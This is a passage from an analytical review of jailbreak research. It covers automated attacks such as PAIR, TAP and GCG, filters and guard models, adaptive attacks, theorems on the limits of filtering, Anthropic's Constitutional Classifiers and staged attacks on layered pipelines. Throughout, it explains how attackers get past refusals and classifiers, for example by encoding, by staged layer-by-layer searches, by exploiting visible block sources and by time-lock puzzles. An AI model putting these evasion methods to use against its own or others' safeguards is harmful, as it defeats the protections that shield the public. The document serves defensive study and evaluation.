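The newest models tested, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in the first half of 2025, so the results do not show how well either attack would work against the flagship models of 2026. Some small models from 2025 were still easy to break, such as Qwen3-0.6B in tests by Maple and colleagues. Flagship models are also harder to test, because a low success rate may be due to the classifiers around them rather than the models themselves.

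### When attackers and targets both improve

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models becomes better at undermining the safeguards of others, especially older ones. Panfilov and colleagues' curve supports this for a fixed target. In the table of implied success rates, a weak attacker succeeds on 9% of requests against a target that scores 62%, while a strong attacker succeeds on 80%. A company that keeps an old model in service therefore faces a growing risk as better open models appear, even if its own product doesn't change.

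The curve predicts no change in the success rate if the target improves as much as the attacker, and a lower rate if the target improves faster. The warning is therefore strongest for old models and much weaker for a new model facing attackers of its own generation.

Capability also explains only part of a target's resistance. In Hagendorff and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024 resisted attacks about as well as o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and Claude 4 Sonnet resisted them far better than either. The early Llama models were also harder to jailbreak than would be expected from their exam scores. A developer's refusal training can apparently affect resistance more than the model's capability does.

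The evidence on reasoning as a defence is mixed. Panfilov and colleagues cite research by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) in which attacks succeeded less often when the target used more computation for reasoning. However, Fortune (2025) reports an attack that exploited the target's reasoning steps and succeeded more than 80% of the time in some tests.

Better models can also help defenders in other roles. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models agreed more closely with HarmBench's classifier when judging harmful replies. A developer could use the same ability in a filter. Developers may also have an advantage because they can use their most capable models for defence while making them refuse to attack other models. Those refusals offer little protection when a model is open, since anyone with the weights can remove the safety training, as Panfilov and colleagues did.

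Hagendorff and colleagues also tried a simple defence by attaching a fixed instruction to every message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had requested harm or escalated towards it. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten requests, only five of 900 messages produced a jailbreak. The researchers did not adapt the attacker to the instruction or measure how many harmless conversations it would disrupt, so the defence might do worse in practice.

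Panfilov and colleagues also used their curve to forecast how often human testers, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, will succeed as models improve. They assumed that a human attacker would score 89.8% on the exam. The median line then implies a success rate of 89% against a target that scores 62%, 31% against one that matches the human's score, and 11% against one that scores 95%.

That forecast depends heavily on small differences near the top of the exam. Because of the logit, an improvement from 90% to 95% counts as much as one from 62% to about 77%, so a few flawed questions could shift the forecast noticeably. People can also do things the attacks in the study could not, such as applying a discovery from one request to the next.

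## Why reworded requests pass the model and ordinary filters

PAIR and TAP keep the attacker's aim and change only the wording, but the wording often determines whether a model refuses, partly because of how developers train models to refuse. Many filters also miss these prompts because they check for signs of attack that a readable, well-written prompt doesn't contain.

### Two ways refusal training fails

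Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these objectives compete. The kitchenware chatbot refuses when someone asks outright for the best rival kettle. But when a customer needs a new filter for a rival's kettle, the chatbot breaks the same rule and names the kettle, because a helpful answer has to include the name.

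Mismatched generalisation occurs because a model learns language from a wide range of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples. It may therefore understand a request that looks nothing like the ones it learned to refuse. If all the shop's examples of requests to refuse were in English, the chatbot might understand and answer one of those requests in Welsh.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas with 30 attack methods on 32 forbidden requests and labelled the replies by hand. To test competing objectives, they compared attacks with closely matched controls. On GPT-4, rules about the form of the reply that made a refusal awkward to write succeeded on 25% of requests, while the reversed rules succeeded on none. Asking for a particular opening to the reply succeeded on 22%, against 6% for a neutral opening. The differences are only eight and five requests, but they suggest that the content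 of the instructions mattered, rather than the presence of extra text.

To test mismatched generalisation, the researchers wrote requests in a standard text encoding. GPT-4 gave forbidden help on 34% of them. GPT-3.5 did so on only 3%, because it was less capable and usually could not make sense of the encoded text.

Combining methods was more effective still. On Claude v1.3, three of the methods used separately succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests, so between them they succeeded on at most 54%. A single prompt that combined all three succeeded on 66%, including some requests on which each method alone had failed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that a model may resist several techniques individually but fail when an attacker combines them, because its safety training didn't cover the combination.

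Training against known attacks helped only a little. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but it also refused a harmless control request in the same format. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 methods still succeeded on Claude v1.3, and at least one succeeded on GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not solve either problem. They point to the training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI method behind GPT-4. In outline, that training maximises

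reward for preferred answers − β × change from the earlier model + γ × fit to ordinary text

where β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The second and third terms preserve the model's fluency and knowledge, but they can also work against refusals, so the conflict is part of the training itself. Larger models, meanwhile, acquire new abilities that the safety examples may not cover.

Both explanations are still hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could test the commercial models only from outside, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for these failures as "insufficiently understood". The two categories are also so broad that almost any successful jailbreak can be fitted into one of them after the fact, so the matched controls are better evidence for the theory than the number of jailbreaks it fits.

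A more recent experiment supports the competing objectives explanation. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) tested a small medical model, which complied with 29% of the requests as written. Presenting a request as legitimate work raised this to as much as 53%, while blunt insistence made almost no difference. Unlike a command, a legitimate purpose gives the model a reason to help, as do PAIR's three approaches. But MedGemma's refusals were weak to begin with, so the effect might be smaller on a better-defended model.

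### Filters that look for unnatural text

The simplest filters ignore what a prompt means and check whether it resembles ordinary writing. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable the text is. For a prompt of n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary sentences score low. The suffixes from GCG, the gradient-based search, tend to score high because their tokens seldom follow naturally from one another.

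Chao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against both PAIR and GCG. They set its threshold at the highest perplexity among the 100 forbidden requests in JailbreakBench, so the filter let through all of those requests in their original wording and blocked only text with higher perplexity.

They also tested SmoothLLM, which relies on the fragility of many attacks. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, sends all the copies to the model and follows the majority of the replies. Chao and colleagues used ten copies with 10% of the characters changed. The table shows the success rates before and after each defence:

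| Attack and defence | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, no defence | 88% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR, perplexity filter | 81% | 17% | 40% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 39% | 10% | 25% |
| GCG, no defence | 56% | 57% | 4% |
| GCG, perplexity filter | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 5% | 0% | 1% |

The perplexity filter stopped nearly all the GCG prompts but few of the PAIR prompts on Vicuna and GPT-4. PAIR's attacker model writes fluent sentences, which give the filter little to detect.

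GPT-3.5 is an exception, since the filter removed two-thirds of PAIR's successes against that model. PAIR may have needed odder prompts to break it, or some prompts may have failed when the researchers sent them again. The published results don't show which explanation is right, so perplexity filters may sometimes stop readable attacks.

SmoothLLM did better against PAIR. A reader can still understand a story about a broken kettle with one letter in ten wrong, but a GCG suffix depends on exact tokens, which change when its characters do. Majority voting magnifies this difference. If each altered copy of a prompt has a 70% chance of working, more than half of ten copies will work about 85% of the time. If the chance is 40%, that falls to about 17%.

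The drawbacks of SmoothLLM are that the model has to answer ten versions of every request and that honest users' prompts get the same random errors as attackers' prompts.

Both defences were tested only on prompts that PAIR had found on the undefended model. The drop from 88% to 39% on Vicuna measures how often those prompts still worked against SmoothLLM, but not how many new ones PAIR could have found with SmoothLLM running.

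### Filters that judge meaning

Llama Guard classifies content as safe or unsafe, however natural the wording. The version in *Tree of Attacks* was Llama-2-7B, a small language model, further trained for this task. After the target answered, Llama Guard received the prompt and the reply. The program returned the reply if Llama Guard classified the pair as safe, and a fixed refusal otherwise.

| Target | TAP, no guard | TAP, guard on | PAIR, no guard | PAIR, guard on |
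|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 100% | 94% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 84% | 60% | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 80% | 44% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 96% | 78% | 76% |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 78% | 86% | 48% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 90% | 81% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 44% | 24% | 48% |

Llama Guard seems to have reduced TAP's success only slightly on most targets, but more on PaLM-2 and Claude 3 Opus. On GPT-4o, TAP's success rate barely changed, but it sent an average of 50 messages per request instead of 16.

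The guard appears to have weakened PAIR more, but the query counts cast doubt on the comparison. Without the guard, each failed search on Llama-2 used 60 messages. With the guard, PAIR failed on 96% of the Llama-2 requests but averaged only 15.7 messages. The failed searches must have ended after about 16 messages on average, which suggests that the guarded runs had a much smaller query budget.

The same problem affects GPT-4, where PAIR failed on 61% of requests with the guard on but averaged only 14 messages. If each failure had used 60 messages, the average would have been at least about 37. Some of the fall in PAIR's success rate from 60% to 39% may therefore be due to fewer tries rather than the guard.

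PAIR's success rate on Claude 3 Opus, by contrast, doubled with the guard on, which is also strange because a filter that only withholds replies cannot make a model easier to jailbreak. With 50 requests, a difference of at least 24 points would arise by chance only about once in 80 comparisons, so something else may have differed between the two runs. The figures support the conclusion that TAP often got past this guard, but they are too unreliable to show exactly how much protection the guard gave.

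### The model and filter as one target

TAP could get past Llama Guard because the search treated the guarded system as a single target. If T(P) is the model's reply to prompt P, the attacker's messages go to a new target T′:

T′(P) = T(P) if the guard passes the prompt and reply; otherwise, a fixed refusal

The search algorithm doesn't need to change, because it can learn from a block by the filter in the same way as a refusal by the model. *Tree of Attacks* does not state that the search ran with the guard on, but the set-up it describes and the changed query counts imply that it did.

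Suppose the kitchenware shop adds an output filter that blocks recommendations of rival products. The attacker, posing as a customer, asks which kettle would suit a small kitchen. The chatbot names a rival's kettle, but the filter replaces the answer with a stock refusal. The attacker then asks for help identifying a kettle the customer already owns. The chatbot names the same kettle, and the filter passes the reply because it reads as repair advice rather than a recommendation. The attacker only needed to know that the first prompt had failed, not that there was a filter.

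When a filter replaces the chatbot's answer with a stock refusal, the attacker learns less than it would from the answer itself, because it can't see how close that answer came to what it wanted. But if the refusal is always worded the same way, the attacker may recognise that it came from a filter. It can then infer that the chatbot may already have complied and that only the wording of the answer needs to change.

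Even without learning from blocks, many tries can overcome a leaky filter. Suppose 10% of an attacker's prompts get forbidden help from the model, and the guard misses 47% of those replies, the rate at which Llama Guard missed jailbreaks when Chao and colleagues tested it as a judge. In a static test that replays one successful prompt per request, the guard stops 53% of them. In a search with 90 tries, each try now has a 4.7% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success is

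1 − (1 − 0.047)⁹⁰ ≈ 99%

If the guard missed only 1% of the forbidden replies, the chance would fall to about 9%. These calculations assume that the tries are independent. They show that a guard can look useful in a static test yet provide almost no protection against a search, but that a much more accurate one could still stop most searches of this length.

Llama Guard's results are weak evidence of how a current commercial system would perform, because it was an early guard model and the targets have since been retired or superseded. The 150-token limit on replies also gave the guard less text to judge, so it might have caught complete answers more easily.

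### Newer guards and unfamiliar prompts

Filters that judge meaning can have the same weakness as refusal training. They learn from examples, so they can miss attacks unlike any they were trained on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, correctly classified 91% of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 34% of the new ones.

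Young suggests that some guards may have seen the public prompts in training, which would partly explain their high scores. Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy of 85% implies that only about a tenth of the prompts were new. Its 34% accuracy on new prompts therefore comes from a much smaller sample than the full test set, but every guard did considerably worse on new prompts. Guards built from language models can also follow the wrong instructions, and two of those tested sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it.

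*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 and 4 and two OpenAI moderation services with attack prompts it had developed against other models. On average, about 82% of the prompts developed against Llama 3.1-8B got past these guards. The test was static, so an adaptive attack might have done better. However, some of the prompts that the guards missed might not have drawn a harmful answer from a well-trained model.

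A filter that is less capable than the model behind it may also fail to understand requests that the model can follow. In the encoding experiment, GPT-4 understood text that would have meant nothing to a filter that couldn't decode it. Wei and colleagues therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. But a guard as large as the model could roughly double the cost of each answer, and it may be unnecessary for many readable jailbreaks, since a small model may recognise dangerous instructions that it couldn't write itself.

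Filters can also hinder an attacker because rewording a prompt to evade one safeguard can make the attack less likely to succeed overall. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a multi-stage defence that first compares each prompt with a collection of known jailbreaks. The researchers took 1,440 jailbreak prompts and had a language model replace words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until each prompt no longer resembled anything in the collection. Of these, 232 got past the first stage, 48 got past the next, and 20 (1.4%) jailbroke the model, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts.

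The synonyms may have removed some of what made the prompts work. But the search adapted to only one stage of the defence and stopped once a prompt was different enough from the known examples. By contrast, the search in TAP's test with Llama Guard continued until the whole guarded system gave an answer. The 1.4% result shows that changing a prompt to pass one filter can make it less effective in other respects. It does not show that the full defence would withstand an attack that adapted using its final replies.

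### When the attack adapts to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

The team used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The automated attacks all follow the same broad cycle as PAIR and TAP, and differ mainly in how much computation the researchers used and how carefully they fitted each attack to its defence.

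Static test results can be very misleading about how well a defence against jailbreaks works. One defence adds an optimised protective instruction to the prompt, and another trains the model to resist examples of attacks. Attacks trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against them at rates of 98% and 100% on HarmBench requests.

Nasr and colleagues also tested four filters, mostly against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. Their search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% against the fourth. Three of the four were small classifiers built on BERT, an older type of language model. Along with each filter's decision, the attacker received its confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. The results therefore show weaknesses in these filters, but not how often PAIR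 or TAP, which receive only the text of the replies, would get past them.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. That effort may matter a great deal to a provider that charges for blocked requests or closes suspicious accounts. The researchers accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, but they found that combining several filters did not solve the underlying problem.

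Their standard for an adaptive test also requires more than running a search with the defence switched on. They consider it inadequate to run generic attacks such as TAP and GCG with small budgets, as researchers often do. TAP's search used Llama Guard's blocks as feedback, but nobody redesigned it to exploit Llama Guard's weaknesses. By this standard, TAP's 84% success rate on guarded GPT-4 is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could have achieved.

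A defence that survives an automated attack may still fail when hundreds of people try their own ideas. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. The people had an advantage in this comparison because there were many of them and one success by any participant was enough.

### Theoretical limits on filtering

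Some researchers have tried to prove that a perfect filter is impossible, rather than breaking filters one at a time. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with computer programs, which language models can read and write. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property of what a program does that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. No filter can therefore identify every harmful program without making a mistake.

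Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited length and memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real systems. It also rules out only perfect classification. A filter that blocked every program would never miss a harmful one, but it would be useless to programmers. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) also argues that what such a cautious filter blocks may itself be needed for safety. For instance, a security team may have to study harmful code to stop it.

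The second argument in *LLM Censorship* does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer using any reversible code the user supplies, and that an encoded answer should count as forbidden if the original is forbidden and the user can decode it. Under these assumptions, a filter that reads only the output, without access to the code, must permit everything or nothing.

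Suppose the shop's filter permits the sentence "Our kettles are quiet" and forbids the name of a rival's kettle. Some reversible code turns that name into the permitted sentence. If the user and the chatbot might have agreed on this code, the permitted sentence might carry the forbidden name, so the filter would have to block it. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted sentence.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "might" to "must". A filter can use probabilities, and someone who asks about noise almost certainly isn't using a secret code. A user would also have to know the rival's name already to choose a code that turns it into that sentence. Glukhov and colleagues recognise this, and describe encryption as more practical because it works on an answer the user doesn't know yet. But encrypted text usually looks like nonsense, and a filter can block it for that reason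 alone.

The strict result also does not cover filters that read the prompt and the answer together, as Llama Guard did in the TAP experiment, because the prompt may reveal the code. PAIR and TAP succeeded mainly with ordinary prose, so this theorem does not explain their success. Their prompts passed because real filters misjudged readable text, and better filters could make fewer such mistakes.

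Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user obtains harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something forbidden. Checking each exchange separately cannot reliably detect this, because each piece may be acceptable by itself. In the extreme case, the chatbot may reply only "yes" or "no", and the user extracts the rival's name one bit at a time. A ten-letter name at eight bits per letter would take 80 questions. This works only if the model answers accurately and the input filter allows the questions. In the more practical version, the user must also know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together.

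Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study input filters that run much faster than the model. They prove, as their main theorem, that for some models an attacker can write prompts that no such filter can tell apart from innocent ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver has to start with a number r, square it t times and keep only the remainder after each division by n:

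f(n, r) = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

For example, with n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can take a shortcut. Multiplying 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 gives 20, and 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 20. The answer is the remainder when 2¹² = 4,096 is divided by 33, which is again 4. The shortcut saves little work here, but it saves an enormous amount when n is huge and t is very large. Cryptographers believe that a solver without the two factors has to do all the squarings in order, and that extra computers in parallel would not help.

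In the proof, the attacker uses the puzzle's answer as the key to encrypt a forbidden request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. The attacker then generates an innocent-looking prompt with a simple language model, using these digits instead of random numbers to choose each word. If "kettle" and "teapot" are equally likely at some point, for example, the next digit decides between them. The prompt is statistically almost indistinguishable from an ordinary one. The target model recovers the digits from the word choices and solves the puzzle, which the filter has too little time to do, then decrypts the request and carries it out.

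The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that there is a large variety of innocent prompts, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It also assumes a target model built to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, but compare it to a flaw in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, that seemed equally artificial until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

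The comparison is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but the theorem proves only that some models defeat every fast input filter, not that GPT-4 or any other commercial model does. It is most relevant to someone who has to filter a model they didn't build and don't trust. A developer whose own model has no hidden decoder faces a different problem, and could also check the answer after the model had decrypted the request.

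Ball and colleagues extend their argument to output filters, including filters that run for longer than the model. Here they assume that the harm is itself hidden in a puzzle, so no efficient filter can recognise it. They note that if harmful outputs are easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. The theorem could therefore apply to a complex business plan whose consequences nobody can foresee. It is much less relevant to instructions that a person could read and follow, which PAIR and TAP are usually used to obtain.

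Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, as SmoothLLM does by changing characters. If the hidden message survives the changes the filter is allowed to make, the specially built model can still recover it. The proof depends on a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in text) that survives those changes.

Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They prove that, under their assumptions, no external filter can guarantee safety for models in general, but only experiments can measure how often attacks get past the filters on a particular commercial model. Neither their theorems nor those of Glukhov and colleagues cover detectors that read a model's activations, because both sets of proofs assume that the filter reads only text.

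## Purpose-built classifier systems and what has got past them

Llama Guard, the filter that TAP often got past, covers many kinds of harmful content. Anthropic and OpenAI have built stricter classifiers for a few subjects where detailed help could lead to mass casualties, especially biological and chemical weapons. Developers can be strict about these subjects because most customers never ask about them.

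### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. Anthropic staff first write a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should allow and block. The rules for chemical weapons permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A constitution for the kitchenware shop might permit advice on descaling any kettle and forbid naming a rival's product. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted categories essential for limiting how many harmless requests the classifiers block.

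Language models then turn the rules into training examples. A model without refusal training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals. Anthropic adds to these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model write new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and adds harmless text from contractors. If a new danger appears, staff can quickly change the rules and generate new examples.

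The first version of the system had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier processed the whole prompt. It also learned to block prompts that tried to set up a code for the answer, because the output classifier received only the answer and might not recognise coded text.

The output classifier scores the reply after every token, so it can stop the model in the middle of a sentence. For a reply of T tokens, its training minimises

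λ × L_text + Σ L_harm(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1 … T

Here y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. After t tokens, the classifier estimates the probability pₜ that the complete reply will be harmful, and L_harm grows as pₜ moves away from y. L_text measures how well the classifier still predicts ordinary text, and λ is the weight given to L_text. Because the sum includes the early tokens, the classifier learns to predict a harmful reply before the harmful part arrives.

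### What the first version achieved

Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% against the version with classifiers. Some of the prompts imitated attacks on classifiers, but the test was static because the set was fixed in advance.

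The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In Anthropic's sample of 5,000 conversations, this was about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Human attackers had tested an earlier prototype for two months. Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to all ten. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task by Anthropic's estimate, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

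One report from that test looked at first like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error in the software around the output classifier, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version of its classifier system to the public for a week and challenged people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four entrants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another entry borderline because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and rework the prompt for several questions. The company paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

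The 3,700 hours are all participants' combined effort, and the winners may have needed only a small part of that. But the test was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants how their answers compared with an unguarded model's, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

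PAIR's judge gives an attacker some of the same help that the grader does, but it has no answer from an unguarded model to compare with.

### Judging the reply together with its prompt

Suppose a customer sends the kitchenware chatbot a numbered list of every kettle on the market and asks which one is quietest. The chatbot replies, "Number seven." If number seven is a rival's product, the reply breaks the rule. A classifier needs both the prompt and the reply to detect this, because the reply gives only a number and the list shows which kettle it refers to.

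Further testing showed that attackers could exploit this gap in the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt alone and then checks each new stretch of the reply together with the prompt.

The attacks that exploited the gap often made the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues used two of them on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Nikolić and colleagues measured this kind of loss, called the jailbreak tax, on older models. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham's team because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

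An exchange classifier costs more because a larger model has to read the replies. To reduce the cost, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it, about a third of the size, and sent on only the exchanges that the smaller one flagged. About 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

Newer models and more efficient software brought the total saving to a factor of 5.4. The arrangement also reduces needless refusals, since a false alarm from the small classifier only triggers a second check.

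The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the activations that the guarded model computes anyway. After each token t, the probe calculates

pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

where ψₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, W and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result into a probability. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

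Training a probe on whole exchanges causes a problem when two replies start the same way. Both might begin with a remark about how kettles work, but only one goes on to name a rival's product. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless. The researchers gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens to stop a single odd word from blocking a reply.

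If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch some attacks that the other misses.

### Results for the successor

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design with paid human attackers, who again had eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

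| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

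The vulnerability rate fell from 0.019 per thousand queries for the old design to 0.005 for the final one, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust, the final one would do at least this well by chance about one time in seven. For the exchange classifier alone, the figure is about one time in four. Together, the three newer designs had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that judging prompt and reply together helps. But the questions, prizes and guarded models also changed between tests.

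The saving in compute is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. That fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. The old design in the table had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and compared with that, refusals fell by only about a third. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

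No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. Nor did anyone find one in the paid test of the middle design, which has the small classifier in front. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testers find a universal jailbreak in a paid test may therefore depend on who they are and what software they have.

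### A staged attack on an open pipeline

Because outsiders cannot take Anthropic's system apart to study how its layers work together, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, built an open imitation. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) put an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open model, and tested several guard models in those two roles. The best was Gemma 2, a general 9-billion-parameter model prompted with instructions and a few examples. It outperformed ShieldGemma, a guard model that Google had derived from the same base model.

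McKenzie and colleagues first attacked this pipeline with PAP, the persuasive-rewording attack. PAP succeeded on none of the unambiguously harmful requests in ClearHarm, with 40 rewordings for each. They then wrote a staged attack, which deals with the layers one at a time and combines the results, and it succeeded on 71% of the requests.

The 71% comes from the best of four versions of the attack. Preparing them took 507 hours on H100s, the specialised processors used to run large models. The attacker also had to know which layer had blocked each attempt.

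In a second test, the researchers prepared the attack on a substitute pipeline that they ran themselves, then used it on the real one. It succeeded on 33% of requests after only 15 processor hours. To save time, they had checked which of the prepared attacks worked on each part of the real pipeline individually, so the test relied on some access to those parts. They argue that an attacker could in principle skip this step and try different combinations on the whole pipeline.

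McKenzie and colleagues favoured the defender by letting the pipeline refuse 15% of harmless requests, which a commercial service could hardly do. However, the pipeline's classifiers were small and had no special training. The 71% result therefore doesn't predict how well a staged attack would work against Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems, although they report finding vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately.

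The 0% success rate for PAP was correct, but a developer who had run only that attack would have thought the pipeline was secure. PAP does not adapt to failures, and McKenzie and colleagues did not test PAIR or TAP.

### Why it matters which layer blocked the prompt

Suppose a system has three layers, and each of them independently lets through one in 100 of an attacker's prompts. If all blocks look the same, the attacker learns nothing until a prompt passes all three layers at once. The chance of this is

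1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

so the attacker needs a million tries on average.

Now suppose that each refusal shows which layer produced it. The attacker can look for something that gets past the first layer, which takes 100 tries on average, keep it, and work on the second layer. The total is

100 + 100 + 100 = 300

The attacker's work for each layer multiplies when blocks are hidden, but only adds up when they are visible. A fourth layer of the same quality would raise the total to 100 million with hidden blocks and to 400 with visible ones.

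The sum is slightly optimistic for the attacker, because a change that gets past the second layer may spoil what worked on the first. McKenzie and colleagues saw this kind of interference when their staged attack did worse than PAP on the model with no classifiers. If each solved layer stays solved in only 80% of later tries, the total becomes 100 + 125 + 156, or about 381, which is still far fewer than a million.

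Multiplying the layers' pass rates also requires the layers to fail independently. If a prompt that passes the first layer has an even chance of passing each of the other two, the overall chance is 1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in 400. The attacker then needs about 400 tries even if every block looks the same. Three classifiers trained on the same data might behave like this, which is a reason to combine detectors that make different mistakes, as Anthropic does with its probe.

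At the time of the study, the interface for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could infer this for GPT-5. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike. This would make testing harder for honest developers, and it would do little against an attack prepared on a substitute pipeline, where the attacker can see everything. Anthropic still indicates when a classifier has intervened.

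### An automated attack on two deployed systems

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated attack on the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI were using for biology. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the attack against the classifiers around Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier for GPT-5. The only feedback the attack used from each query was whether the classifier had flagged it.

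The researchers scored the answers by the share of expected technical details they contained. Without the attack, both systems scored 0%.

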